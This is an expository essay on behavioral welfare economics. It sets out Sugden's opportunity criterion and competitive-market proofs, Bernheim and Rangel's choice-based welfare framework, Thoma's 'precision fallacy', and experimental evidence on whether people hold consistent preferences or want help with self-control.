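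## Sugden's alternative: judge by opportunity, not by preference

Thoma's worry about discarding mistaken choices arises only if the analyst tries to judge what is good for people. Sugden proposes that economists give up this aim and ask instead what people are free to obtain. He first set out this standard in *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) and developed it in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*.

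Sugden wants to save an old argument for markets, that they give consumers whatever they want and are willing to pay for. Economists call this consumer sovereignty and usually explain it by saying that markets satisfy people's preferences. That explanation is hard to defend if people have no consistent preferences. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden replies that a sovereign says what she wants, which may be different tomorrow, and other people supply it. She doesn't report her preferences to an observer who then decides how much weight to give them.

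### Why a person might want to be free to change her mind

In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously* (2005), Sugden imagines going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and passing a cabinet of cold drinks. He is thirsty, but the drinks are all sweet and he dislikes sweet drinks. After some hesitation he buys one. If the cans had been on a lower shelf, he would have walked past. He realises he could easily have decided otherwise, but he still values having been able to buy the drink. Although his preference for the drink is unstable, he believes on reflection that it is good to be able to act on such preferences.

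Changing one's mind can also cost money. In Sugden's example, Joe can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000, and can later sell it back for £9. He prefers the ticket to £11 when he is unhappy, but prefers £9 to the ticket when he is happy. He can't predict his mood, and each is equally likely. If he is unhappy when he can buy the ticket and happy when he can sell it, he ends up £2 poorer with no ticket. In either mood, he thinks this is worse than never having bought it.

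A planner might want to protect Joe by banning resale, or by banning the ticket altogether. Sugden assigns a utility of 0 to never buying and −1 to buying and reselling, whatever Joe's mood. Keeping the ticket is worth 2 to Joe when he is unhappy and −2 when he is happy. If he is unhappy when tickets go on sale, the three arrangements have these expected utilities:

| Arrangement | By unhappy Joe's preferences | By happy Joe's preferences |
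|---|---|---|
| Joe can buy and resell | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Joe can buy but not resell | 2 | −2 |
| Joe cannot buy | 0 | 0 |

Unhappy Joe would ban resale, and happy Joe would ban the ticket. An analyst who took any weighted average of the two columns would also favour one of the bans.

Sugden reaches a different answer by treating Joe as one continuing person who wanted to buy and did, then later wanted to sell and did. Joe can admit that he lost £2 and still regard both decisions as his own. Sugden defines one outcome as dominating another if Joe would rank it higher in every mood. Never buying dominates buying and reselling. But once Joe has the ticket, his only options are to keep it or sell it for £9, and neither dominates the other. Since he might want either, a ban on resale would take away an opportunity, as a ban on buying would at the earlier stage. By this standard, the arrangement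 with no bans is the most valuable of the three.

The argument shows that Joe can consistently value this freedom, which is all Sugden intends it to show. Sugden thinks many people do value being able to satisfy their desires as they arise, and that they don't need to justify this further. But someone who would rather have the £2 isn't making a mistake, and the criterion represents her interests less well than Joe's.

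### Advice to citizens

Sugden is a contractarian. He looks for arrangements that each citizen could accept from her own point of view, whereas most welfare economists write as if they were advising a planner who wants to do good. People often ask him what he would do if a mild nudge could help the morbidly obese. Collins (2018), in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, quotes his answer: "I am not a benevolent autocrat, nor the adviser to one." Sugden also objects to Thaler and Sunstein's remark that "we" should try harder to help "them" save for retirement, because nearly all of their readers have to save for a pension and very few design pension schemes.

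Replying to commentators on his book, Sugden compares his role to that of a financial adviser. A 30-year-old choosing a pension plan can see that, other things being equal, a larger pension would be better for her than a smaller one, even if she doesn't know whether she will spend it on a cruise, care in old age or a home for stray dogs. Her adviser can recommend the larger pension without judging which of these would be good for her. The comparison is convincing for money, which is useful for almost any purpose, but less so for an option that she already expects to regret taking.

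Bernheim suggests that behavioral welfare economists could also address their advice to citizens, and Sugden partly agrees. Most people would admit that they don't read all the small print in an insurance contract, so they might welcome a regulator who made insurers display the important clauses. Sugden contrasts this with Sunstein's argument for fuel economy standards, that car buyers neglect running costs even when a label shows them. If buyers don't believe they neglect these costs, Sugden thinks a contractarian cannot recommend the standards to them on this ground.

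He also accepts Brennan and Kliemt's (2021) distinction, in *Sugden's community of advantage*, between what people want as voters and what they want as customers. The residents of a small town might vote to protect its traditional shops and then drive to a new hypermarket. Sugden says he is advising people as customers, but he doesn't claim that their preferences as customers have more authority than their preferences as voters. A citizen could therefore accept his advice about markets and still vote to restrict them.

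### What the criterion requires

Sugden holds that more opportunity is better than less for one person considered alone. This test doesn't work for a whole economy, because people's opportunities depend on one another. If many people start buying wine, its price rises and everyone else can afford less of it. He therefore asks what people could achieve by trading together.

*Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (Sugden 2016) gives a precise version of this approach for an economy in which people exchange fixed stocks of goods. Each person's opportunity set contains all the trades open to her. A trade specifies how much of each good, including money, she gains or gives up. A combination of trades, one for each person, is feasible if the gains and losses of every good cancel out. A person's trade is dominated if her opportunity set contains another that would leave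 her with more money and the same amount of everything else.

An economy satisfies the opportunity criterion if

1. the trades that people actually choose are feasible together; and
2. in every feasible combination of trades that their opportunity sets do not allow, at least one person's trade is dominated.

So if the economy rules out some combination of trades, at least one person needed for those trades has a better deal available and no reason to take part. A stronger version of the criterion applies the second condition to every group of people, counting only what the group's members own. The criterion does not refer to preferences, although Sugden's definition of dominance assumes that people always want more money.

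### Why competitive markets satisfy it

Suppose that anyone can buy or sell loaves of bread at $2 each. Ann complains that she had no opportunity to buy three loaves from Bob for $5. But Bob could sell those loaves for $6, so his side of the deal is dominated. If Ann had offered $7, her side would be dominated, because she could buy three loaves for $6. A deal at $6 was already open to both of them.

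The general proof uses the same reasoning. Let p_g be the price of good g, with the price of money set at 1, and let q_ig be the amount of it that person i gains (or gives up, if negative). The market value of her trade is

v_i = Σ_g p_g q_ig.

When a group of people trade only with each other, the gains and losses of each good cancel out, so their values of v_i add up to zero. If every v_i is zero, the market offers each person her trade or a better one. Otherwise v_i is negative for at least one person, who could get the same goods and keep more money by trading at market prices. Every competitive equilibrium therefore satisfies both versions of the criterion, even if people's choices are completely inconsistent.

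Sugden also proves a partial converse, that in a very large economy only trade at close to a single set of prices satisfies the stronger version. Suppose one person can buy bread at a low price and sell it at a high price, while another has to buy high and sell low. With only these two people, the arrangement can satisfy the stronger version. But if we add an exact copy of each person, it fails, because the two people with the bad prices could trade with each other at a price in between and the arrangement doesn't allow it.

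McQuillin and Sugden (2012), in *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences*, extend the theorem to trade over several periods. Sugden, in *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, works through their main example, an economy with two periods and many identical consumers. Each has one unit of wine and one unit of "money", which stands for all other consumption. In the first period, each consumer acts on the utility function

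u₁ = ½(¾ ln m₁ + ¼ ln w₁) + ½(¾ ln m₂ + ¼ ln w₂),

where m and w are the amounts of money and wine he consumes in each period. He expects to care more about money than wine in both periods. But when the second period comes, the weights have switched to ¼ for money and ¾ for wine.

If consumers trade only with each other within each period, wine costs ⅓ in the first period and 3 in the second. Traders who foresee this can profit by buying wine in the first period and selling it in the second. Competition among them raises the first price and lowers the second until wine costs 1 in both periods.

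| | First-period consumption | Second-period consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Without traders | 0.5 money, 0.5 wine | 0.5 money, 0.5 wine |
| With traders | 0.75 money, 0.25 wine | 0.25 money, 0.75 wine |

With traders, each consumer sells half a unit of wine in the first period and buys half a unit back in the second. Sugden describes this as an exchange between the consumer and himself at a later date. The traders have given him a new opportunity, and in each period he does what he wants at the time.

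But the traders make him better off only by his second-period preferences, because he has more wine. He is worse off by his first-period preferences, which also covered the second period, since u₁ is about −0.84 with traders and −0.69 without them. A planner who trusted the first-period preferences would want to keep the traders out. Sugden therefore has to defend the traders by appealing to the value of the opportunity itself.

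The theorem applies only if prices clear the market. Sugden proves separately that such prices exist, but his proof relies on assumptions, such as that demand changes smoothly with prices. He cannot derive these assumptions from rational choice, so he offers them as plausible generalisations about behaviour. The criterion also doesn't measure distribution, so a market can satisfy it even if someone with nothing to sell can buy nothing.

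Real shops may also make it hard to see prices. According to Collins, Sugden supports rules against confusing pricing in his book, such as requiring firms to give a combined price for a printer and its cartridges. He also supports cooling-off periods for offers designed to rush people into a decision. These rules help people use their opportunities. Sugden wouldn't call a calorie label a failure if diners kept ordering the same food.

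### If every choice counts

Bernheim and Rangel also defend competitive markets without assuming that consumers choose consistently, but they use P*. They call an allocation of goods a weak generalized Pareto optimum if no feasible alternative is better for everyone according to P*. They show in Theorem 7 that every competitive equilibrium is optimal in this sense if the analyst treats all choices as welfare-relevant.

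We can see why by considering an economy without production. Suppose some other allocation gave each person a bundle that P* ranks above the one she chose. She could not have afforded that bundle, because she would never have chosen her own if it had been available. Each person's new bundle would therefore cost more than everything she owned at the start. Together, the new bundles would cost more than all the goods in the economy, which is impossible. To extend the result to production, Bernheim and Rangel assume that firms maximise profits. They conclude that whether markets are efficient depends on how firms behave, not on how consumers do.

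| | Sugden's theorem | Theorem 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No group lacks a feasible trade that all its members might want | No feasible alternative is better for everyone by P* |
| Main assumptions | Everyone can trade at the same market-clearing prices, and people always want more money | Markets clear, firms maximise profits, and every choice counts |
| What it leaves out | Distribution, production, and whether people use their opportunities well | Distribution, and the possibility that some choices are mistakes |

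The standard of optimality in Theorem 7 becomes easier to satisfy as people become less consistent. Each conflict between choices removes a comparison from P*, which makes it harder for any alternative to count as better for everyone. If P* ranked nothing, every allocation would be optimal. Bernheim and Rangel illustrate this with two people trading two goods. The optimal allocations form a line in the Edgeworth box when both people are consistent, and the line widens into a band when one is not.

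The theorem can also fail once the analyst discards some choices as mistakes. If he ignores purchases by people who misunderstood what they were buying, the remaining choices may show that another allocation would be better for everyone. Bernheim and Rangel call this a new class of market failure and cite their earlier analysis of addiction as an example. Sugden's theorem still holds in such cases, but only because it does not imply that people are better off with what they buy.

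### Comparing amounts of opportunity

Bernheim expects the opportunity criterion to share a weakness of P*, which often cannot rank options unless the analyst first discards some choices. Sugden replies that P* cannot rank some options because people's choices conflict, whereas his criterion does not compare their choices. He is right that inconsistent behaviour cannot make the criterion less decisive.

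Bernheim's other objection is that an economy either satisfies the criterion or doesn't. Most reforms remove only some restrictions on trade, and the criterion can't be used to judge whether such a reform is an improvement. Sugden accepts this and sketches an extension. For each group of people, the analyst lists the feasible combinations of trades that their opportunity sets allow, together with those in which someone's trade is dominated. Opportunity increases if a reform adds combinations to these lists without removing any.

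Sugden gives the example of two economies that don't trade with each other, each in its own competitive equilibrium. Suppose a bottle of wine costs $1 in one and $3 in the other, and the price settles at $2 after they open their borders. People could already make any trade within their own economy that everyone involved might want. Now they can also make such trades with people in the other economy, so opportunity has increased.

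However, a wine drinker in the first economy now pays $2 for what used to cost $1. As Sugden says, opportunity can increase by his measure even when some individuals' opportunity sets shrink. The measure doesn't count her old purchase as a lost opportunity, because anyone who sold her the wine for $1 would be turning down $2 from somebody else. This is a reasonable way to describe what people can achieve by voluntary trade, but it gives the wine drinker no reason to welcome the change. The extension also doesn't rank a reform that lengthens one group's list but removes something from another's, so Bernheim's complaint about indecisiveness applies after all, although for a different reason.

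### When people want fewer options

Suppose a woman is trying to give up smoking. Every evening she passes a shop, wants a cigarette and buys a packet, and every morning she regrets it and wishes the shop had refused to serve her. Looking back, she thinks she would do better with fewer options.

Sugden's criterion gives the opposite answer. In the evening she prefers smoking to not smoking, so not smoking doesn't dominate smoking, and the chance to buy cigarettes counts as valuable to her. Letting her decide each morning whether the shop may serve her that evening would add no value. In the formal theory of his 2005 paper, Sugden accepts that an opportunity to restrict one's own future choices has zero value, even though this might be the opportunity she wants most.

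Competition may not help her either. If one shop agreed to turn her away, another could profit by serving her. Sugden acknowledges that markets tend to supply ways for people to bind themselves and also ways to escape. Some restrictions therefore work only if the law prohibits transactions that both parties want at the time, and the criterion counts against such laws.

Sugden thinks cases like the smoker's are exceptional. Critics often cite Iyengar and Lepper's jam experiment, in which a wider choice seemed to put shoppers off buying, but he notes that later research did not replicate it and that Amazon and Wal-Mart thrive by offering enormous ranges. This is a good reply to the claim that people generally dislike choice, but it has little bearing on the smoker, whose problem is a single product. Sugden accepts that people may want outside help to resist harmful and addictive products, and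 that he may need to amend his criterion for such products. In his later reply to commentators, he concedes that his book was perhaps too casual in doubting how often people recognise such problems in themselves.

Dold and Rizzo argue that someone who cares about her sense of agency, the feeling that she is competent and in control of her life, might also prefer a smaller set of options. *Taking psychology seriously*, a later critique, likewise finds opportunity alone insufficient. Sugden treats agency much like health, as something people can pursue by using their opportunities, for instance by taking a more interesting job for less pay. But he grants that a hypermarket might change its customers' tastes and, through them, the life of a whole town, including residents who never shop there. Those residents cannot avoid the effect by choosing differently, and he concedes that his book did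 not consider this possibility.

Sugden's 2005 paper suggests treating a desire that the smoker disavows as if it belonged to another person, so her evening purchases would no longer count as opportunities for her. This works well if she disavows the desire even while buying the cigarettes. But if she defends the purchase every evening and regrets it every morning, Sugden would have to decide which of her judgments to trust, and he designed the criterion so that nobody would have to.

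## Do people have consistent preferences to recover?

The smoker who defends her purchase every evening and regrets it every morning may have a settled view of smoking that one of these judgments misrepresents, or she may have only the two judgments. An economist who wants to purify her preferences needs the settled view to exist, or at least some fact about her that determines what she would prefer if she were consistent. Infante and colleagues argued that error-free reasoning might not supply such a fact. That fact might instead lie in how her attitudes fit together.

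### Coherence instead of good reasoning

A person is procedurally rational if she forms her beliefs and preferences by sound reasoning. She is structurally rational if they are consistent with one another, however she formed them. Suppose a billionaire offers you a fortune to believe that p is true, that p implies q, and that q is false. If the money would save humanity from extinction, good reasoning might lead you to accept, if you could believe all three, but your beliefs would contradict one another.

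Infante and colleagues objected that psychology gives us no grounds to believe in an error-free reasoner. Defenders of purification can appeal instead to structural rationality, as Thoma (2026) discusses in *The precision fallacy*. On this view, a person's purified preferences are the ones she would have if her attitudes were coherent but otherwise as close as possible to her actual attitudes. This doesn't require a perfect reasoner inside her, because she might become coherent after a friend pointed out a mismatch.

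Hausman's example of Joe and the cake fits this definition. The philosopher John Broome holds that rationality requires someone who intends an end to intend any means that he believes is necessary and up to him. Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that he has to choose the fruit to do so, and knows that the choice is his. If he intends to take the cake instead, his attitudes conflict. Replacing that intention with an intention to take the fruit removes the conflict, so Joe's purified preference is for fruit.

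This is a good answer to the complaint about psychology, but whether Joe is incoherent depends on what he believes. If he thinks an occasional slice of cake does no harm, he can intend to stay healthy and eat the cake without being incoherent.

It is also unclear why the preferences of a coherent Joe should matter to the actual Joe, who doesn't have them. A defender can reply that preferences are only evidence of what is good for people, as Hausman holds. If a coherent Joe's preference for fruit would be good evidence of what is good for him, it may be equally good evidence about the actual Joe, who differs only in being less coherent. If the actual Joe would swap the fruit for a chocolate bar, and perhaps pay extra to do so, that is a reason not to hand him fruit, but it doesn't show that eating fruit would be bad for him.

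The reply is less convincing if becoming coherent would change what is good for the person. Suppose a woman wants a concert career and a quiet life, and believes she can't have both. A coherent version of her might have given up music and be content with a quiet life, but that is little evidence of how the actual woman would fare without music.

### More than one way to be consistent

Joe could also become coherent by giving up his intention to stay healthy. This changes one intention, just as giving up the cake does, so neither version of Joe is obviously closer to the real one. A defender of purification can break the tie with general knowledge about well-being, for example that health is usually good for people. If Joe's attitudes were already coherent and he wanted the cake, his preference could still outweigh this general knowledge.

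In other cases no such truth is available. Thoma imagines someone choosing between three flats at the same rent:

| Flat | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | Small | Medium | Short |
| D | Medium | Short | Long |
| E | Large | Long | Medium |

She compares them in pairs and prefers whichever has more advantages. D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature. Her preferences therefore form a circle. To break it, she has to reverse at least one of them, and any one will do:

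- If she reverses her preference for D over C, the ranking is C, E, D.
- If she reverses her preference for E over D, the ranking is D, C, E.
- If she reverses her preference for C over E, the ranking is E, D, C.

Each repair changes a single preference, and after each one a different flat ranks first, so counting the changes can't identify her true preference. An economist might give some attitudes more weight than others, so that a deep value outweighs a passing wish. But the economist would then need to know how much a short commute matters to her compared with a large flat, which she may never have decided.

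Thoma calls such attitudes fuzzy and thinks they explain many violations of expected utility theory. Even a single aim can be vague. Suppose someone wants a tasteful flat and sees a long series of flats, each differing from the one before by something as small as a door handle. She is indifferent between any two neighbours because such a small change can't make a tacky flat tasteful. Yet she strictly prefers the clearly tasteful last flat to the clearly tacky first one, so no transitive ranking fits all these attitudes.

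She may be unable to decide between C and D without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, she would prefer D if it were even slightly larger. But someone who finds C and D hard to compare may find C just as hard to compare with a slightly larger D.

Thoma grants, for the sake of argument, that rationality requires people to satisfy expected utility theory. Money-pump arguments give the woman with circular preferences a reason to settle on some ranking, but no reason to pick one ranking over another. Similarly, someone who chooses Gambles 1 and 4 in Allais's problem may have no settled attitude to risk that she could use to decide which of the two choices to give up. Thoma gives the name "precision fallacy" to the inference that, because people ought to have precise preferences, economists can measure their welfare precisely before they have formed any.

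An economist who commits this fallacy may correct behaviour that does no harm. A person who wavers harmlessly between two flats is not acting against her interests, even if she ought to make up her mind. The economist may also use his own values to supply the missing preference, for instance by assuming that everyone who wavers between cake and fruit really wants fruit. Breaking Joe's tie by appealing to health raises the same worry. It may be sensible, but the result no longer comes from Joe's attitudes alone.

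Thoma does not claim that all inconsistency comes from fuzzy preferences. The household that picked the more expensive electricity tariff had a precise aim but failed to achieve it, and an economist can recover that aim.

### When true preferences depend on context

A person may also have definite preferences in each context that differ between contexts. Abrahamson argues in *Permissible preference purification* (2023) that this possibility does not justify abandoning true preferences as a standard, and that economists should instead investigate what in the person's decision-making makes each choice depend on context. The answer determines whether they may correct the choice, and in some cases it supports a definite judgment about welfare.

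In the coffee mug example, one owner might ask $7 for her mug because she has grown fond of it. Her valuation depends on ownership for a reason she accepts, so an economist should not reduce it. Another owner might ask $7 because he wrongly believes that a replacement would cost $10. If he would accept $4 once he knew that the shop sells the same mug for $4, his first answer was a mistake and the economist can correct it.

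A third owner might feel reluctant to sell her mug for less than $7 but see no reason why owning it should matter. That seems to let an economist correct for the effect of ownership, but she may be just as unsure about the $3 she would have named as a chooser. The economist would then know why the two figures differ, and that something is wrong, but not what figure to use.

Under Abrahamson's proposal, economists therefore need to find out which contexts matter to a person, rather than find a preference that doesn't depend on context. This is easier to investigate, because people can often say whether they have grown fond of a mug. The answer can also differ between people who behave identically. The mug experiment alone could not show which answer applies to each seller, because randomly assigning people to be sellers or choosers reveals the average effect of ownership but not each seller's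 reason for valuing the mug as they do.

### Four conditions that conflict

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *Inferring Welfare from Observed Choices*, set out what an economist has to give up when choices depend on context. Let x C_γ y mean that a person chooses x over y in context γ, and let x ≻_γ y mean that x is better for her than y in that context. Standard welfare economics satisfies four conditions:

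1. **Normative individualism:** x ≻_γ y only if she chooses x over y in at least one context. If she chooses x over y in every context, then x ≻_γ y.
2. **Choice context-independence:** C_γ = C_γ′ for all contexts γ and γ′. She chooses the same way everywhere.
3. **Normative context-independence:** ≻_γ = ≻_γ′ for all γ and γ′. What is better for her is the same everywhere.
4. **Consumer sovereignty:** ≻_γ = C_γ for every γ. In each context, what she chooses is what is better for her.

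If her choices never vary across contexts, the first two conditions imply the others. When she chooses x over y in one context, she does so in every context, so normative individualism implies that x is better for her than y in every context. Her welfare ranking therefore matches her choices and is the same in every context.

Now suppose she would keep a mug rather than take $5 if she owned it, but would take the $5 if she didn't. By consumer sovereignty, the mug is better for her when she owns it and the $5 is better when she doesn't. Her welfare ranking then changes with the context, which violates normative context-independence. If we keep the ranking fixed, it must contradict one of her choices, which violates consumer sovereignty. Normative individualism doesn't determine which option is better, because she chooses each in one context.

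The clash follows in one step from the definitions, but an economist can still keep normative context-independence if he can justify overruling one of the choices. A justification that works in general is hard to find. An earlier version of Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's paper, *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, had the subtitle "an impossibility result", but it concluded only that a general method for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones might be impossible.

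Tversky and Kahneman's problem about an epidemic expected to kill 600 people shows how hard it can be to identify what people truly prefer. Of 152 people, 72 per cent chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the researchers told another 155 people that 400 would die under the certain programme, only 22 per cent chose it. The wording should not affect which programme is better, but as Lecouteux and Mitrouchev point out, an economist can't know in advance whether a person ought to be cautious or take the gamble.

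According to Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, economists who purify preferences give up consumer sovereignty, while Sugden gives up normative context-independence. This description fits Sugden a little awkwardly, because he does not use his opportunity criterion to claim that people are better off with what they choose. Kahneman proposes measuring welfare by adding up moments of pleasure and pain, which gives up both normative individualism and consumer sovereignty, since a person's choices no longer determine what is good for her.

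On this classification, Bernheim and Rangel keep all four conditions by drawing conclusions only where a person's choices agree. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev assume for convenience that a person's welfare ranking is complete. Without that assumption, an economist can leave the mug and the $5 unranked in every context. The economist then satisfies normative individualism and normative context-independence, and gives up consumer sovereignty only for pairs of options where the person's choices conflict.

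The classification also depends on what the economist counts as context. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev imagine a voter who supports a politician, Smith, without knowing that his team artificially boosts his visibility on social media. An economist may think this manipulation ought to matter to the voter, but the voter might regard it as ordinary campaigning and vote for Smith anyway. Like Abrahamson, the economist needs to know what matters to the person, whose choices alone may not reveal it.

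The later version, *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2026), is more critical of purification. It argues that defining welfare in advance may violate normative individualism, which Lecouteux and Mitrouchev consider the most desirable condition to keep. For example, if someone smokes in every context, a purifier who insists that refusing cigarettes is better for her ranks refusing above the option she always chooses. The paper proposes a weaker form of consumer sovereignty that allows for error and gives a choice full authority only if the person knows what is influencing her.

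### Letting people reconsider

An economist can show a person her inconsistent choices and ask what she wants to do, instead of correcting them by formula. Savage revised his own choices this way, but he had written the axioms and was probably more inclined than most people to accept them. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tried the approach on students in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974). They presented the Allais problem with written arguments for and against the axiom that the common answers violate. Many students still violated the axiom after reading the argument for it. If most people had consistent preferences that a clear explanation could bring out, we would expect more of the students to have followed the axiom after reading that argument.

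In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck found more support for the axioms. They asked laboratory participants which of several axioms they wanted their decisions to satisfy, with money at stake in the answers. The participants then chose between lotteries. If their choices broke an axiom they had selected, they could revise the choices, withdraw their support for the axiom, or leave the conflict unresolved. Many wanted to follow the axioms, and many revised their choices to do so.

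This is better evidence of a mistake than an inconsistency alone, because the participants had accepted the rule their choices broke. But someone can accept a rule without having preferences that satisfy it. The woman with circular preferences could accept transitivity, see that she had violated it, and reverse any one of her three choices. Her revision would show that she wanted a consistent ranking, but not that she had held that particular ranking all along.

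Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about risky retirement investments. They then pointed out inconsistencies in the students' answers and let them choose again. On average, the new choices were more consistent with almost all of the axioms of expected utility theory. The exception was an axiom related to regret, which suggests that the students did not simply accept every principle they were shown.

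These results are compatible with three explanations. Students may have found a preference that their first answers misrepresented, or formed one when they saw the conflict. They may also have changed an answer because the experimenter's question implied that something was wrong with it. Letting people keep an inconsistency, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, because pointing out a conflict suggests that it needs fixing.

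All three explanations predict that the share of people who become consistent will rise, so researchers can't use it to distinguish between them. The direction of revision is more informative. If people had a prior preference, those who started under different frames should tend to arrive at the same choice. They should also make that choice weeks later, under either frame, without a reminder of the earlier conflict. This still would not be conclusive, because the way an experimenter explains the conflict could push everyone in the same direction, so researchers would also need to vary how they explain it.

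When someone reconsiders a choice, it may not matter much whether she discovered a preference or created one. An adviser can follow her new choice either way, as long as she understands it and stands by it. The distinction matters a great deal when an economist uses her revision to correct other people's choices. If people discover preferences they already had, those who never reconsidered may already have similar ones. But if people create preferences when they reflect, as Bernheim's account of constructed judgments would suggest, those who never reconsidered have no such preference for the economist to satisfy.

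### Do people want help with self-control?

People who have a goal, know that they keep failing to act on it, and would like help may be the most likely to have a stable preference. In *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?* (2016), Sugden accused Thaler and Sunstein of switching between two readings of "better off, as judged by themselves". They sometimes seemed to mean people who admit to a self-control problem, and at other times anyone whose supposed true preferences differ from their choices. Sugden accepted that the phrase makes sense for people who admit to such a problem, but doubted that there are many of them.

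Sunstein replied with examples in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017). Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and is glad when his doctor sends reminders. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and quits after the government puts graphic pictures on cigarette packets. In both cases the person has the same aim before and after the nudge. Sugden agrees about these cases, which don't require anyone to reconstruct a hidden preference.

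They disagree about people whose judgment depends on the nudge. In one of Sunstein's examples, Mary's employer could enrol her in a cheap health plan or an expensive one with better coverage, and she would be content with whichever she got. Sunstein accepts that the employer can use her judgment only to rule out plans she would dislike. To choose between the others, the employer would have to investigate her welfare directly or find out what informed people usually pick when they have to decide for themselves.

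Sugden (2017), in a reply also called *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, doubts that approval after a nudge is even this informative. Sunstein describes a patient, Thomas, whose doctor persuades him to have an operation by emphasising what he would lose without it. Thomas is happy with his decision, but if he read a website emphasising the risks shortly before the operation, he might wish he had refused. His approval may last only while he sees the decision as the doctor framed it.

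To test Sugden's claim that few people acknowledge a self-control problem, Sunstein surveyed about 200 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. He told them that many people believe they have an issue of self-control, "whether large or small", mentioning eating, smoking, drinking and saving, and then asked whether they had any such issue themselves. Seventy per cent agreed (55 per cent somewhat and 15 per cent strongly), 22 per cent disagreed and 8 per cent were neutral.

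Sugden objects that it is very easy to answer yes, since one small problem in any part of life is enough, and that opening the question with what many people believe is itself a nudge. Both objections are fair, but the survey is still evidence against the idea that hardly anyone admits to such problems. However, someone who admits to saving too little has not said that she wants help eating less cake.

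Sunstein also cites surveys in which strong majorities in countries including the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia supported nudges towards healthy living. Sugden replies that people may want the government to nudge others while putting up with being nudged themselves. One study that Sunstein relies on found the same level of approval whether it described a nudge as affecting "people" or "you", but Sugden cites another with conflicting results.

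Sugden suggests looking at how many people use devices that restrict their own choices. His example is a British betting firm with 2.7 million online users, which let gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts for a fixed period. Customers locked about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one in 900. Locking an account is stronger evidence of a wish for help than a survey answer, because the gambler gives up access to the account. But we can't infer from this figure how many gamblers have a problem. Many users may bet only rarely, and those who most need to lock their accounts may be the least able to make themselves do it.

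## Which choices are mistakes, and who decides?

A gambler who locks her betting account on Monday and tries to place a bet on Tuesday has made conflicting choices. An economist who wants to satisfy her true preferences must decide which choice expresses them. Bernheim and Rangel would also discard a choice they had good reason to distrust, though they don't look for true preferences. They accept that counting every conceivable choice might produce so many conflicts that choice would be almost useless as a guide.

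When an analyst removes a choice from the welfare-relevant domain, P* keeps all its existing comparisons and may gain new ones. For instance, P* may rank $5 above a mug if he discards the choices a person makes when she owns the mug, and the mug above $5 if he discards the choices she makes when she doesn't. Since he can get either ranking by selecting which choices to discard, he needs a reason for discarding them that doesn't depend on the ranking he wants.

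### A circular definition

Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences. Bernheim points out that this is circular if they also infer those preferences from the choices that are not mistakes. Suppose a woman orders an apple for next week but takes a Mars bar instead when the day comes, and an economist calls the Mars bar a mistake. If he justifies this by saying that her order showed she truly prefers the apple, he has assumed that the order was not itself a mistake. Someone who trusts the choice made on the day can use the same argument to call the apple order a mistake.

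Outside information can let an analyst identify mistakes without circular reasoning. If a household picks the more expensive of two electricity tariffs, an economist can call the choice a mistake by assuming only that the household would rather pay less for the same electricity. Regret is less helpful because relying on it favours a person's later judgment over her earlier one, and the analyst still has to justify that.

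Bernheim also worries about claims that no choice could contradict. He imagines Norman, who never orders salad, and an economist who says that Norman prefers salad but always acts from habit. If nothing would ever lead Norman to order salad, Bernheim sees no reason to believe that salad would make Norman better off by his own judgment. An economist who says that a choice is distorted should be able to describe a setting without the distortion.

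### Asking people which of their choices should count

When the gambler locked the account, she chose between her own choices. Bernheim and Rangel call this a meta-choice and argue that an analyst cannot settle the conflict simply by following it.

If we want the woman with the snacks to decide whether her order or her choice on the day should count, we have to ask her before the snack arrives, so she is again deciding in advance, as she was when she ordered the apple. If people over-intellectualise their pleasures when they choose in advance, as some argue, her verdict has the same fault as her order. Her verdict can't show whether advance choices or immediate ones are the better guide.

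More generally, adding a choice between choice situations to the welfare-relevant domain can't resolve a conflict in Bernheim and Rangel's framework. Such a choice is itself a choice situation. Its menu contains everything the person could have obtained in the original situations, and its ancillary condition describes the procedure, in which she first picks a situation and then an option. Extra choices can remove comparisons from P* but never add any, so to resolve the conflict the analyst would also have to discard the original choice that the new one contradicts.

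To justify discarding a person's ordinary choice, an analyst has to explain why her choices between choices deserve more weight. If he appeals to what she would choose on that question, he needs a choice at a still higher level, and there is no natural place to stop. Her choices might also form a cycle, or reverse at every level.

The gambler's lock can still be useful evidence. She may explain that by evening she has lost track of how much she has already spent. The analyst can check that explanation against her betting account, and it gives him a reason to distrust her evening bets without treating the lock as a superior kind of choice.

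### Looking for mistakes in the pattern of choices

Perhaps an analyst could identify mistakes from the way a person's choices fit together. Bernheim and Rangel consider several rules of this kind and try them out on a common model of impatience. In period t, a person values a plan of consumption c at

u(c_t) + β[δu(c_{t+1}) + δ²u(c_{t+2}) + …].

Here δ is the ordinary discount for each period of delay, and β, which is less than one, is an extra discount on everything in the future. For example, if β is one half and δ is one, everything in the future counts at half its value.

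A coherence rule would keep groups of choices that satisfy the standard axioms and ignore isolated anomalies. An impatient saver, for example, can commit to a lifetime plan in a single decision or decide afresh each period. Many economists think a single decision reflects one point of view and a series of decisions mixes several, so the rule would discard the series. Single decisions made on different dates still conflict. Yet Bernheim and Rangel prove that, when she divides a fixed sum between periods at a given interest rate, the only welfare optimum is the plan she would choose in the first period. If that period is short, β hardly affects the plan, which is close to what a patient person would choose.

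The proof depends on nobody being able to choose past consumption. After the first period, she can no longer choose between plans that differ in first-period consumption, so only her first decision ranks them. That decision prevails because the comparison leaves out her later points of view, which does not show that it was her wisest decision. A more basic weakness of the rule is that any single choice is coherent by itself. An analyst therefore has to say how large a coherent group of choices must be before it counts, and Bernheim and Rangel have no general answer.

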